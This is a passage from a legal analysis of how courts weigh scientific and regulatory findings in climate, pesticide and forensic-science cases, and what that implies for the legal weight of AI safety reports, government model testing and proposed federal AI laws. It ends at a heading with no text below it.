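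The IPCC had put that range in a chapter, not in the summary that governments approved line by line. But governments had referred to it in UN climate negotiations, and the Supreme Court relied on those references as well as on the IPCC. A figure evidently does not need line-by-line approval if states have accepted it in some other way. The judges also made their task easier by choosing the bottom of the range. Because the IPCC had separated developed countries from the rest, they could ask whether the Netherlands had a good reason to do less than others in its group.

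In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women, who are at particular risk in heatwaves, won a case in the European Court of Human Rights. Switzerland did not dispute the IPCC's findings. The court used them to establish that climate change threatened the women's rights and that little time was left to act, but not to set a percentage by which Switzerland had to cut emissions. The court held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had never worked out how much more carbon dioxide it could emit (its remaining carbon budget).

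A judge can more easily order a government to produce a figure than choose the figure herself, but such an order may achieve less. The committee of governments that supervises compliance with the court's rulings accepted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions, but Walker-Crawford and colleagues report continuing doubts about whether the Swiss targets reflect a carbon budget at all.

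Governments have continued to lose such cases. In January 2026, in a case about the Caribbean island of Bonaire, the Hague District Court found that the Netherlands had violated human rights, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Fair Share Obligations in Climate Change Litigation* (2026).

### Dividing a global total

The IPCC estimates what the whole world would have to do to keep warming below a given level. To derive one defendant's duty from that estimate, a court needs a rule for dividing the effort, which climate science cannot provide.

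A country's share of the remaining carbon budget depends heavily on the rule used to divide it. Walker-Crawford and colleagues cite an estimate that, from the start of 2025, the world could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Energy use produced almost 40 billion tonnes in 2024, so at that rate the budget would last a little over three years. A hypothetical country with 1% of the world's people and 2% of its emissions would emit about 0.8 billion tonnes a year. Its share would be 1.3 billion tonnes, or about 20 months of emissions, if states divided the budget by population, and 2.6 billion tonnes, or 39 months, if they divided it by current emissions.

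A country may have no carbon budget left if its past emissions count, and the claimants in *Neubauer v. Germany* argued that this was already true of Germany. The German Constitutional Court acknowledged the argument but did not adopt it. It still found the climate law partly unconstitutional because the law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to future generations.

Katalin Sulyok's *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) describes how the ICJ's judges drew different lessons from the IPCC. Judge Yusuf used its data on emissions since 1850 to argue that rich countries should bear responsibility in proportion to their past emissions. Judge Nolte emphasised its finding that about 42% of those emissions had occurred since 1990, as emerging economies produced a growing share. Both judges cited sound figures but disagreed about fairness.

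### Shell: agreed science, but no figure

In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% between 2019 and 2030, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie and several others. The order also covered emissions from customers who burn Shell's fuel. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order, although it agreed with Milieudefensie on many points.

The court accepted that there was a broad consensus that the world needed to cut net emissions by 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. It held that Shell had its own duty to help, under an unwritten standard of care in Dutch law, and that complying with existing regulations was not enough to meet it. It even thought society could expect more of Shell than of most companies, because Shell had been a major supplier of fossil fuels for over a century. But 45% was a global average. Some countries, industries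 and companies would have to cut more and others less, and the court could not determine Shell's share.

The court quoted figures from the International Energy Agency that illustrate the difficulty. In the agency's 2021 plan for reaching net zero, emissions by 2030 fall about 60% for coal, 35% for oil and 18% for gas. Two years later the agency changed the figures to 28% for oil and 23% for gas. That change would have lowered the target for a company that sold only oil by seven percentage points and raised a gas company's target by five. A company whose emissions came equally from oil and gas would have had to cut them by about 26% under either version. That is far below 45%, because much of the global cut comes from coal.

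Milieudefensie replied that, since nobody had divided the total among companies, each company should obviously cut by the same percentage, and that Shell might have to cut more than the average. Those are reasonable proposals for sharing the effort, but not scientific findings. The court also thought the published scenarios for oil and gas varied too much to provide a figure for the industry. It doubted that an order would do much good, because if Shell stopped reselling other producers' fuel, customers could buy it from someone else.

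The claim over emissions from Shell's own operations and from the energy it buys failed because the court saw no sign that Shell was about to break any duty it might have. Shell already planned to cut these emissions by 48% between 2019 and 2030, and by the end of 2023 it had reduced them by 31% from their 2016 level.

The court's refusal to set any percentage is open to criticism. Milieudefensie had asked for 35% or 25% if the court would not order 45%, and the court could have looked for the minimum reduction that every defensible way of sharing the effort would require, much as the *Urgenda* courts took the bottom of a range. Without a percentage, Shell's duty is very difficult to enforce. Milieudefensie made that objection when it took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

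The Supreme Court heard the appeal on 22 May 2026. It will decide whether the lower court applied the law correctly and explained its reasoning adequately, and will not consider new facts. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Meanwhile a Paris court ruled in June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers' use of its oil and gas, as reported by Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*

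### One house in Peru

In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, sued the German power company RWE over the flood risk to his house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz. The house is below a glacial lake that has grown as the glacier above it melts, and ice or rock falling into the lake could flood the city. He wanted RWE to pay about 0.47% of the cost of flood defences, because researchers had estimated that the company was responsible for that share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions.

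In *Lliuya v. RWE* the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that, in principle, German property law could make a large emitter liable for a danger on another continent. That was a considerable victory for climate claimants, but Lliuya still had to prove that the danger to his house was serious enough. Court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house in the next 30 years at about 1%, and expected any floodwater to be too shallow and slow to damage it seriously. The court dismissed his claim in May 2025 without having to decide how much RWE's emissions had contributed.

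The IPCC's conclusions about melting glaciers could not have helped Lliuya on this point, because he needed evidence about one lake, the slopes around it and the ground between the lake and his house. He had to prove that a flood was likely because he was asking for protection against future damage. Someone suing over past damage does not have to prove this, but does have to prove what caused the damage.

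### When a finding becomes a legal standard

Rioseco accepts tribunals using the IPCC to define "greenhouse gas" or to establish that the seas are warming, but he is concerned about judges going on to derive legal duties from scientific findings. A state that endorses a scientific report does not thereby consent to a legal obligation. The Law of the Sea Tribunal wrote that states should weigh science together with "other relevant factors", but gave little indication of how. A state could therefore breach a standard that it never agreed to and that comes mostly from a scientific report.

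Writing about the ICJ opinion in Völkerrechtsblog, Sulyok argues that science should inform a legal decision but cannot determine it, and that the only firm limit is that judges should not contradict robust science. The ICJ kept science and law separate by distinguishing harmful emissions from wrongful ones. Every tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, whoever emits it, but a state acts unlawfully only if it breaks a legal duty. Judge Yusuf thought this distinction "completely detached from empirical realities". Sulyok thinks that without it, scientists would in effect be deciding who was legally responsible.

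Her answer is convincing on responsibility but does not fully address Rioseco's point, because both tribunals still used the IPCC's findings to decide how much care states must take. Negligence lawyers may find this less troubling than he does, because negligence law already requires people to take more care when the possible harm is more serious. A judge can therefore use a scientific report to establish how serious the harm is, then apply a legal rule to decide how much care is required.

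### How the International AI Safety Report compares

Like the IPCC's reports, the International AI Safety Report is a synthesis that governments commissioned, but it lacks most of the features that made those reports persuasive in court.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Delegates of member countries agree the summary line by line | None; a panel that governments nominated gives technical feedback |
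| Review | Experts and governments comment on successive drafts | Specialists, the panel, civil society and companies comment; the writers decide what to adopt |
| Uncertainty | Fixed terms, some with percentages | Terms such as "plausible", without percentages |
| Maturity | Six full assessments since 1990 | Two editions since January 2025 |
| Treaty backing | A UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, with a temperature goal | No treaty that sets an agreed limit on AI risk |

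The lack of government approval would matter most if someone sued a government. In negligence cases, the defendants are more likely to be AI companies, and government approval of a report wouldn't bind a company, just as it didn't bind Shell. Shell did not dispute the climate science, probably because decades of research had made it very hard to dispute. An AI developer would have more to dispute, because the evidence on AI is newer and in places thin, and the report leaves some of the largest questions open.

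International environmental law also helps courts deal with gaps in the evidence. Under the precautionary principle, which Foster finds throughout the ICJ's opinion, states may not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay preventing serious harm. A claimant in a negligence case cannot rely on that principle directly, because she still has to prove foreseeability and breach.

The AI report has one advantage over the IPCC's as evidence against companies, because several of the largest developers received the 2026 edition in draft. Receiving the draft did not mean agreeing with it, but these companies would struggle to claim later that they had never heard of a danger it warned about.

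The absence of a treaty is more serious. States had already agreed on the temperature goal, so judges could ask what it would take to meet it. States have no such agreement on how much risk an AI developer may impose on other people, so a judge would have to decide that herself, as Judge Hand did when he held that the tugs should have carried radios.

The problem that defeated Milieudefensie may be less of an obstacle in AI cases. A court has to work out a company's share of a global emissions cut before it can tell that company what to do, but many AI precautions apply in full to each company they cover. For example, if research showed that developers of highly capable models should protect the weights from theft, no company with such a model could argue that its share was unknown.

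## Regulators' findings: when they persuade and when they bind

Unlike IARC and the IPCC, a regulator can order a company to act. American courts usually do not treat compliance with a regulator's requirements as a complete defense. But in June 2026 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of Roundup's label barred a cancer patient's claim that the label should have carried a warning. That result depended on one clause in a pesticide statute, and no federal statute gives CAISI's findings the same effect.

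### Obeying the rules as evidence of care

In negligence cases against suppliers, New Mexico's uniform jury instruction *Ordinary care; evidence* states that complying with government rules "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive". The same sentence covers industry customs and codes, so New Mexico treats compliance as Judge Hand treated custom in the case of the tugs without radios. Most American courts follow this rule, which goes back to *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892). In that case, the Supreme Court let a jury consider whether a railway should have posted a flagman at a Detroit crossing, although no law required one.

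Regulators must set one minimum for a whole industry, often years before the accident, and they usually know less about a product than the company does. Compliance is therefore strong evidence if the regulator examined the precaution the claimant says was missing, but weak if the regulator never considered it.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, a person who violates a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. One excuse is that obeying would have been more dangerous. Violating a regulation can therefore be enough to establish that a defendant was negligent, but complying with one is rarely enough to establish that the defendant took reasonable care.

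A claimant may also argue that a product was defective, which in many states does not require proof that anyone was careless. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* explains that the traditional rule lets jurors hear about compliance in these cases too, but a few states do not follow it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court kept such evidence out of products liability cases in a decision with a lead opinion by Justice Mundy (2023). If a Pennsylvania court treated an AI model as a product, its developer might not be able to tell the jury that the model had met every government standard.

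### Different degrees of proof

Walter Allen worked in maintenance at a Baton Rouge hospital for more than 20 years and sometimes replaced cylinders of ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. He died of brain cancer, and his widow and son sued the gas's manufacturer. Public health agencies had classified ethylene oxide as a carcinogen. The family's three experts used the agencies' "weight of the evidence" method, which assesses human studies, animal studies and cell biology together.

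The trial judge in *Allen v. Pennsylvania Engineering Corp* excluded all three experts, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. Judge Jones (1996) reasoned that agencies try to reduce the public's exposure before people fall ill, so they sensibly act on less proof than the "more likely than not" standard that a civil court requires.

The family's evidence had other weaknesses. The agencies had relied partly on studies linking the gas to cancers of the blood and lymphatic system, and no human study had found a statistically significant link to brain cancer. Brain tumours had appeared in one strain of rat but not in mice. Nobody had measured how much ethylene oxide Allen breathed at work, and Jones remarked that the experts knew more about how much he got from smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. The family would probably have lost even if agencies and courts used the same threshold.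 But Jones's point about thresholds is sound, and it applies to any official body whose job is to give early warning.

Regulators can also accept a risk that a court might not. The federal pesticide statute requires the EPA to prevent "unreasonable" risks, and Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026) quotes the definition, which takes into account a pesticide's economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. The agency could reasonably approve a pesticide that saved farmers $500 million a year and caused illnesses that cost $50 million. Someone who fell ill might still be able to prove, without contradicting the approval, that the pesticide caused her illness and that a cheap change to the sprayer would have prevented it.

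### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after using Roundup for about 20 years. In 2019 he sued Monsanto in a Missouri state court, arguing mainly that the label should have warned him about cancer. The jury agreed and awarded him $1.25 million, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the verdict (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). A great deal of money depended on Monsanto's appeal. The company had settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, and some 65,000 more were pending in state courts, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*.

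The EPA first registered Roundup in 1974, and *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (Aidala, Burchi and Hansen, 2026) traces the reviews that followed. In 1985 an EPA review called glyphosate a possible human carcinogen, but the agency's scientific advisers thought the data equivocal, and the agency changed its mind after another animal study. Every EPA review since 1991 has concluded that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer in people who follow the directions. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the EU reached similar conclusions. IARC did not, as Durnell's side could point out.

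The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) makes the label part of a pesticide's approval. Nobody may sell most pesticides until the EPA has registered them. Before registering a pesticide, the agency must determine that its label contains every necessary warning and is not false or misleading. The manufacturer must then use that label and faces civil and criminal penalties for changing it without permission. A section headed "Uniformity" prevents states from imposing "any requirements for labeling or packaging in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Such a clause pre-empts state law, meaning that federal law displaces it.

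On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned for the majority that a duty under state negligence law counts as a labelling requirement, as both parties accepted, because a company that must pay damages for omitting a warning is in effect ordered to add it. The EPA's decision that Roundup's label needs no cancer warning is also a requirement, and one that state law cannot alter, "including state tort suits" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell*). Because Durnell's claim sought a warning on a label that the EPA required to have none, it asked for something additional and different, and the statute barred it.

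The majority relied heavily on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale blocked state safety claims. The law firm Dechert describes the pre-emption clause in that case as materially identical to the one in Monsanto's. An earlier pesticide case, *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), was less favourable to Monsanto. Texas peanut farmers said that a weedkiller had damaged their crops, and the Court held that states may enforce duties equivalent to the federal ones. Kavanaugh distinguished *Bates* because it concerned how well a product worked, and the EPA examines safety but not effectiveness when it registers a pesticide.

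Durnell had four replies. He argued that Missouri and FIFRA both required an adequate warning, so his claim added nothing to federal law. The majority said this comparison was made at "far too high a level of generality", because the EPA had already decided what an adequate Roundup label had to contain. He argued that the EPA had exceeded its powers in making its label decisions binding, but the statute expressly requires the agency to decide whether labels comply. He cited a provision that registration is no defence to an offence under FIFRA, which the majority said covers the government's own enforcement actions, not private lawsuits. Finally, he worried that an approved label could fall behind the science. The majority answered that manufacturers must report new safety information, anyone may petition the EPA, and courts can review the agency's actions.

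Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. She read the federal requirement as the ban on "misbranding", which means selling a pesticide with a false label or without a necessary warning. In her view, the EPA's approval was only evidence that a label satisfied the ban, and the agency could be wrong. If a label broke the ban, a state could hold the manufacturer liable for the same failing without adding a requirement. She accepted that a state could not require the word "WARNING" where federal rules specified "CAUTION", but no federal rule set the wording for long-term dangers such as cancer.

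Her best evidence was an episode involving Roundup itself. According to Texas A&M AgriLife, the EPA approved a Roundup label in 1999 that did not mention that the product could leak, then found that it could, and penalised Monsanto for misbranding even though the company had used the approved label. This is hard to reconcile with the majority's statement that the EPA does not bring such cases over approved labels, and it shows that approval does not prevent the agency from later acting against the manufacturer. It is less helpful on the question before the Court, which was whether a Missouri jury may overrule the agency. On that question, the word "Uniformity" favours Monsanto.

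### Why the EPA's view defeated the claim

The Supreme Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer or whether the EPA had read the studies correctly. Aidala and colleagues rightly describe the case as about institutional authority rather than toxicology. Durnell's warning claim would have failed for as long as the EPA's approval stood, even if the agency had been wrong about every study. If the EPA had no power to register pesticides or approve labels and had only published the same conclusions in a scientific report, the jury could have preferred IARC's conclusions and found for Durnell.

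The *Hardeman* jury was free to disagree with both agencies and did something like that. The EPA's scientific view had not changed by the time of *Durnell*, but the Supreme Court had settled what legal effect that view had under the statute.

Lawyers disagree about how widely the decision applies. Dechert expects it to help companies in other industries, and notes that the majority listed similar clauses for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics, nutrition labels, and meat and poultry. Michael Herz, a law professor writing in The Regulatory Review, thinks its influence ends with pesticide labels, because the decision rested on one provision of one statute. The two views are closer than they look, because *Durnell* gives a company a good argument if one of those other clauses covers it, but almost none otherwise.

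### The claims that survive

The ruling removed the most successful claim in the Roundup litigation. Aidala and colleagues list others that may continue, depending on the facts and state law: bad design or manufacture, negligent testing, fraud, and breach of warranty. Beveridge & Diamond's *SCOTUS* points out that states can still ban a pesticide within their borders, even though they can't rewrite its label.

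Some warning claims may survive too. Beveridge & Diamond reads the decision as covering warnings that the EPA has not required, "at least where EPA has affirmatively evaluated the risk". A claimant could therefore argue that the agency never looked closely at the danger that injured her. Wiley's *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) also predicts this argument. She would need to compare the agency's file with her injury in some detail.

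In October the Supreme Court sent a California man's $28 million award back to the lower court because of *Durnell*, according to Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*. Trials have continued, and later that month three women with cancer lost one against Monsanto in St. Louis, Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (2026) reports. In what Law360's *Monsanto Cleared In Latest Roundup Trial After $90M Ask* calls the first Roundup trial since the ruling, their lawyers had asked for $10 million to $30 million each.

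In the surviving claims, the EPA's finding is again only evidence. A jury deciding whether Monsanto should have designed a safer weedkiller may give the agency's reviews great weight or side with IARC. The same finding could therefore defeat one part of a claimant's case before trial and be challenged through cross-examination in another.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

Agencies had lost some of their influence over judges two years earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Since the 1984 case *Chevron*, federal judges had accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Herring fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats, and the Supreme Court used their case to overrule *Chevron*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's reading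 persuasive, and they must respect a statute that validly leaves a decision to the agency.

*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review agencies' factual findings. A federal judge asked to set aside an agency's decision generally considers whether the agency had adequate evidence and explained itself rationally, rather than weighing the science again. If an environmental group challenged the EPA's conclusion about glyphosate directly, a judge who would have weighed the studies differently might still have to uphold it.

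*Durnell* is consistent with both points. The justices interpreted FIFRA themselves and concluded that Congress had given the labelling decision to the EPA. They did not need to review the agency's science because nobody had asked them to set the registration aside.

Both kinds of deference apply only in lawsuits about what an agency did. In a negligence claim between a patient and a company, or between a hacked business and an AI developer, the agency is not a party and its decision is not under review. A developer therefore could not use *Loper Bright* to have a CAISI test result thrown out, and a claimant could not use the rule on factual findings to make jurors accept one.

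### The 2026 executive order

CAISI does not register models, and developers do not need its approval to release them. No pre-emption clause covers its findings. If CAISI tested a model and found nothing alarming, the developer could offer the result as evidence of care, but it would be weaker than ordinary evidence of compliance because CAISI would not have required the developer to take any precautions.

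President Trump signed an order on AI security on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order instructs agencies to protect government systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on security. Most importantly, the order creates a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has authority over the standard and decides which models meet it and so count as "covered frontier models". The scheme is voluntary, and participating developers are asked to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners".

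In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that when one official both sets the standard and applies it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. A judge might not even be able to see the standard. If a claimant could prove that the developer knew of the NSA's designation, that would be good evidence that the developer knew its model was unusually capable of hacking. Falling below the threshold would help a developer much less, because the threshold is for advanced capabilities, and a model that could never hack a power grid might easily hack a dentist's computers.

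Even if the NSA published everything, its findings would not have the same legal effect as the EPA's. Developers take part voluntarily, so the scheme imposes no federal requirement on them that could conflict with a state's negligence law.

### What a federal AI law would need

For an AI finding to defeat a negligence claim as the EPA's did, Congress would have to give an agency the job of deciding whether a particular model, with particular safeguards, was fit for release. It would also have to make the developer follow that decision and stop states from requiring anything further, in words broad enough to cover private lawsuits.

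The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from the summer of 2026, contains a pre-emption clause, but the clause probably would not displace ordinary negligence law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would last three years and focus on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Negligence law does not seem to fit that description, because it applies to surgeons and tug owners as much as to AI developers. The draft's federal testing programme is also voluntary. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption of state laws is so sweeping.

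On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part of the draft on overseeing frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it. The AI policy news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and that neither it nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. None of the three bills is law.

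One of those rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This is similar to registering a pesticide, but because the Act has no clause displacing state negligence law, approval would be only evidence of care. A refusal could carry more weight, because a developer that released its model anyway would violate a federal statute. Under the Restatement's rule, a court could treat that violation as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed.

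Laws that require paperwork would help a developer even less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage their models' risks. A developer that complied could prove that it had a plan, but the jury would still have to decide whether the plan was good enough.

Congress could also take a middle course by letting a favourable assessment create a presumption of reasonable care, which the claimant could try to rebut. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint under which models would need an assessment, expected to come from private assessors, but developers would stay liable for severe harms. There would be no blanket safe harbour (a rule protecting everyone who complies). The Institute suggests that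 government assessors could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

That warning is also a reason to be careful with pre-emption. A jury that learned the assessors had rushed their work could give the result less weight. But under a clause like FIFRA's, a rushed approval would block a claim just as a thorough one would, until the agency or a reviewing court changed it.

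### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives scientists a formal role but does not let them decide the outcome. It provides for a panel of up to 60 independent experts, who may not be tied to any AI developer. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. It can also do so if it has reason to suspect that a model belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

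The Commission then decides what to do. It can demand documents from the developer or test the model itself. If the risk turns out to be serious, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Nothing in the Act makes an alert binding on a judge hearing a claim for compensation. A reason to suspect a risk is much less than a claimant has to prove, so a court that followed *Allen* would not accept an alert as proof that the model caused her loss. But a developer that knew about the alert and changed nothing could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. The EU's design also avoids the problem Liu found in the American order, because the scientists who issue alerts do not decide what happens to the model.

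## Advisory reviews and court-appointed panels

AISI and CAISI examine evidence but cannot order a developer to do anything. Other official advisers without that power have had mixed success in American courts. Two reviews of forensic science, in 2009 and 2016, warned that little research supported several kinds of evidence that judges had admitted for decades. Most judges kept admitting the evidence, though many restricted what witnesses could say. In the lawsuits over silicone breast implants, a judge appointed four scientists to answer his questions, and their report lowered the value of the claims before any jury had seen their testimony.

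### Two reports on forensic science

A gun leaves fine scratches and dents on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. A firearms examiner fires test shots from a suspect's gun, compares the marks under a microscope with those on bullets or cases the police found at the scene, and decides whether they agree well enough to have come from the same gun. How much agreement is enough depends on the examiner's judgment.

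In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scientists that advises the US government, found that "little rigorous systematic research" supported the basic premises of many forensic methods, as *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* recounts. In its chapter on the courts, *The Admission of Forensic Science Evidence in Litigation*, the committee partly blamed judges and lawyers, who often lacked the scientific training to evaluate such evidence.

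The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) was more specific. Its report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) proposed a test called foundational validity. A method passes if studies show that an examiner gets the same result twice from the same samples, that different examiners agree, and that measured error rates are low enough for the method's intended use. A court would then ask whether the examiner in the case could apply the method reliably and had done so.

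Nobody can inspect an examiner's judgment directly, so PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which researchers give many examiners samples whose true source is known and count the mistakes. Many older firearms studies used a closed set, where every bullet came from one of the guns provided, and examiners could find some answers by elimination. PCAST found only one suitable firearms study. It included 2,178 comparisons in which the cartridge cases came from different guns. Examiners correctly ruled out the gun in 1,421 of them, wrongly declared a match in 22, and called the other 735 inconclusive. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers:

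22 / (22 + 1,421) = 1.5%, or about 1 in 66.

Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 46. The error rate falls to 1.0% if inconclusive answers count as correct, and rises to 35% if they count as mistakes, on the view that the examiner should have ruled the gun out. PCAST's calculation seems most useful to jurors who have heard an examiner declare a match, since an inconclusive comparison would not have led to that testimony.

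Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, objects that the studies did not allow a second examiner to check the work, whereas accredited laboratories have procedures for catching an examiner's mistakes. The error rate in practice may well be lower, but a court would need a study that included such checks to know by how much.

### What judges did with the reports

Stuckey (2025) writes that courts almost always admitted firearms evidence until the last few years. The National Institute of Justice's database, *Post-PCAST Court Decisions Assessing the Admissibility of Forensic Science Evidence*, covers decisions made after the second report, with entries up to August 2024. It has 76 entries involving firearms comparison.

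| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| Judge admitted the evidence, or an appeal court upheld its admission | 41 |
| Judge admitted it but limited the testimony | 16 |
| Appeal or review court reversed, or ordered a new hearing or trial | 6 |
| Appeal court found an error but thought it harmless | 5 |
| Judge excluded evidence | 5 |
| Other | 3 |

In seven of the first 41, prosecutors had themselves offered limits on the testimony. The entries are not a random sample of trials, and a few prosecutions appear twice, but it is still striking that none of the five exclusions kept a living firearms examiner from testifying for the prosecution. Two excluded defence experts, one excluded a claimant's expert in a civil case, one concerned DNA on a handgun, and one kept out old transcripts of witnesses who had since died.

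Judges had several reasons for not following PCAST, and most of them could also apply to an AI report. Less than three weeks after publication, a federal judge in Illinois admitted firearms evidence and quoted PCAST's statement that admissibility was a matter for the courts. The Seventh Circuit later held that a trial court could read the report and decline to give it "dispositive effect". In 2021 a California appeal court called the report "undeniably credible and concerning". But the state's test was whether a clear majority of the relevant scientists had stopped accepting the method, and one critical report did not prove that.

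The report also became dated, partly because researchers carried out the additional black-box studies PCAST had called for. By 2024 prosecutors could argue that firearms comparison now met PCAST's own criteria, and a judge in Washington, D.C., agreed. If CAISI reported that nobody had tested a safeguard properly, a developer could likewise respond by testing it.

Some defendants could make little use of the report because they lacked a suitable witness to present it. In Missouri, an appeal court noted that the defendant had called no expert to establish that the forensic reports were authoritative. In fingerprint cases, federal judges in New York and Washington State excluded defence experts who relied heavily on other people's writing, although the defence could still question the government's examiner about PCAST. Judge Chhabria took a similar view of experts who repeated IARC's analysis.

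Where judges imposed limits, they usually stopped examiners from claiming certainty or from saying that no other gun could have fired the bullet. *Up to the Courts*, an article for judges, recommends using such limits instead of choosing between full admission and exclusion. In *U.S. v. Cloud* (2021), a federal judge in Washington State let the examiner say only that the gun could not be ruled out. The judge also decided to tell the jury that only three studies met minimum design standards, and that their false-positive rates could be as high as 1 in 46, 1 in 200 and 1 in 67. This was probably the best use any court made of PCAST's work, because it gave jurors numbers they could use to judge the witness.

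### *Abruquah v. State*

Maryland's highest court went further in June 2023, when it voted four to three to order a new trial for Kobina Abruquah. According to Newsday's *Maryland's highest court limits use of ballistics evidence at trials*, he was convicted of murder in 2013 after an examiner testified, without qualification, that bullets from the scene came from a gun Abruquah had acknowledged was his.

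Chief Justice Fader (2023), in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, accepted that firearms comparison is generally reliable for some purposes. Conduit Street's *Maryland Supreme Court Rules on Expert Witnesses Testifying in Cases Involving Firearms* (2023) explains that an examiner may say whether marks on a bullet are consistent or inconsistent with those on bullets from a known gun. But the studies did not support naming that gun as the source. One problem was that examiners in the studies sometimes answered "inconclusive", and if some of those answers were mistakes, the published error rates would be too low. The majority used PCAST's criticisms extensively but examined the studies itself, including newer ones, so its decision does not depend on PCAST's authority.

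The examiners' professional association, AFTE, replied that the court had overlooked the foundations of their work, minimised the role of jurors and left the meaning of "unqualified" testimony vague. The last complaint has some merit. A Maryland appeal court has since held one examiner's testimony inadmissible under *Abruquah*, but in another case an appeal court allowed testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes (Mealey's, *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says*, 2025).

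### When a government rejects its own advisers

The Justice Department never accepted PCAST's advice on admissibility. Attorney General Loretta Lynch, who served under the same president as PCAST, told The Wall Street Journal in September 2016 that the department would not adopt it. PCAST (2017) answered its critics in an addendum. PCAST had asked the department for any further studies that would support the disputed methods, and the department had none to add.

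On 13 January 2021, a week before a new president took office, the Justice Department published an unsigned statement rejecting several of PCAST's claims. One was that comparing marks belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. In its press release, which HSToday reprinted, the department acknowledged that several courts had relied on PCAST when limiting firearms testimony. The Innocence Project (2021), which works to free wrongly convicted people, protested to the department. Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), written on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the department to retract the statement.

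The Justice Department prosecutes people using this kind of evidence, so its disagreement with PCAST's report should have carried little weight on the science, but it still had an effect. In 2022 the Nevada Supreme Court declined to consider the report in a case about shoe prints, saying that existing case law could settle the issue and noting that the department had since rejected key parts of the report. An AI developer could similarly cite another government department's statement rejecting a CAISI finding. The judge would need to ask whether that department had done its own testing and what it stood to gain.

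### Four scientists for 27,000 cases

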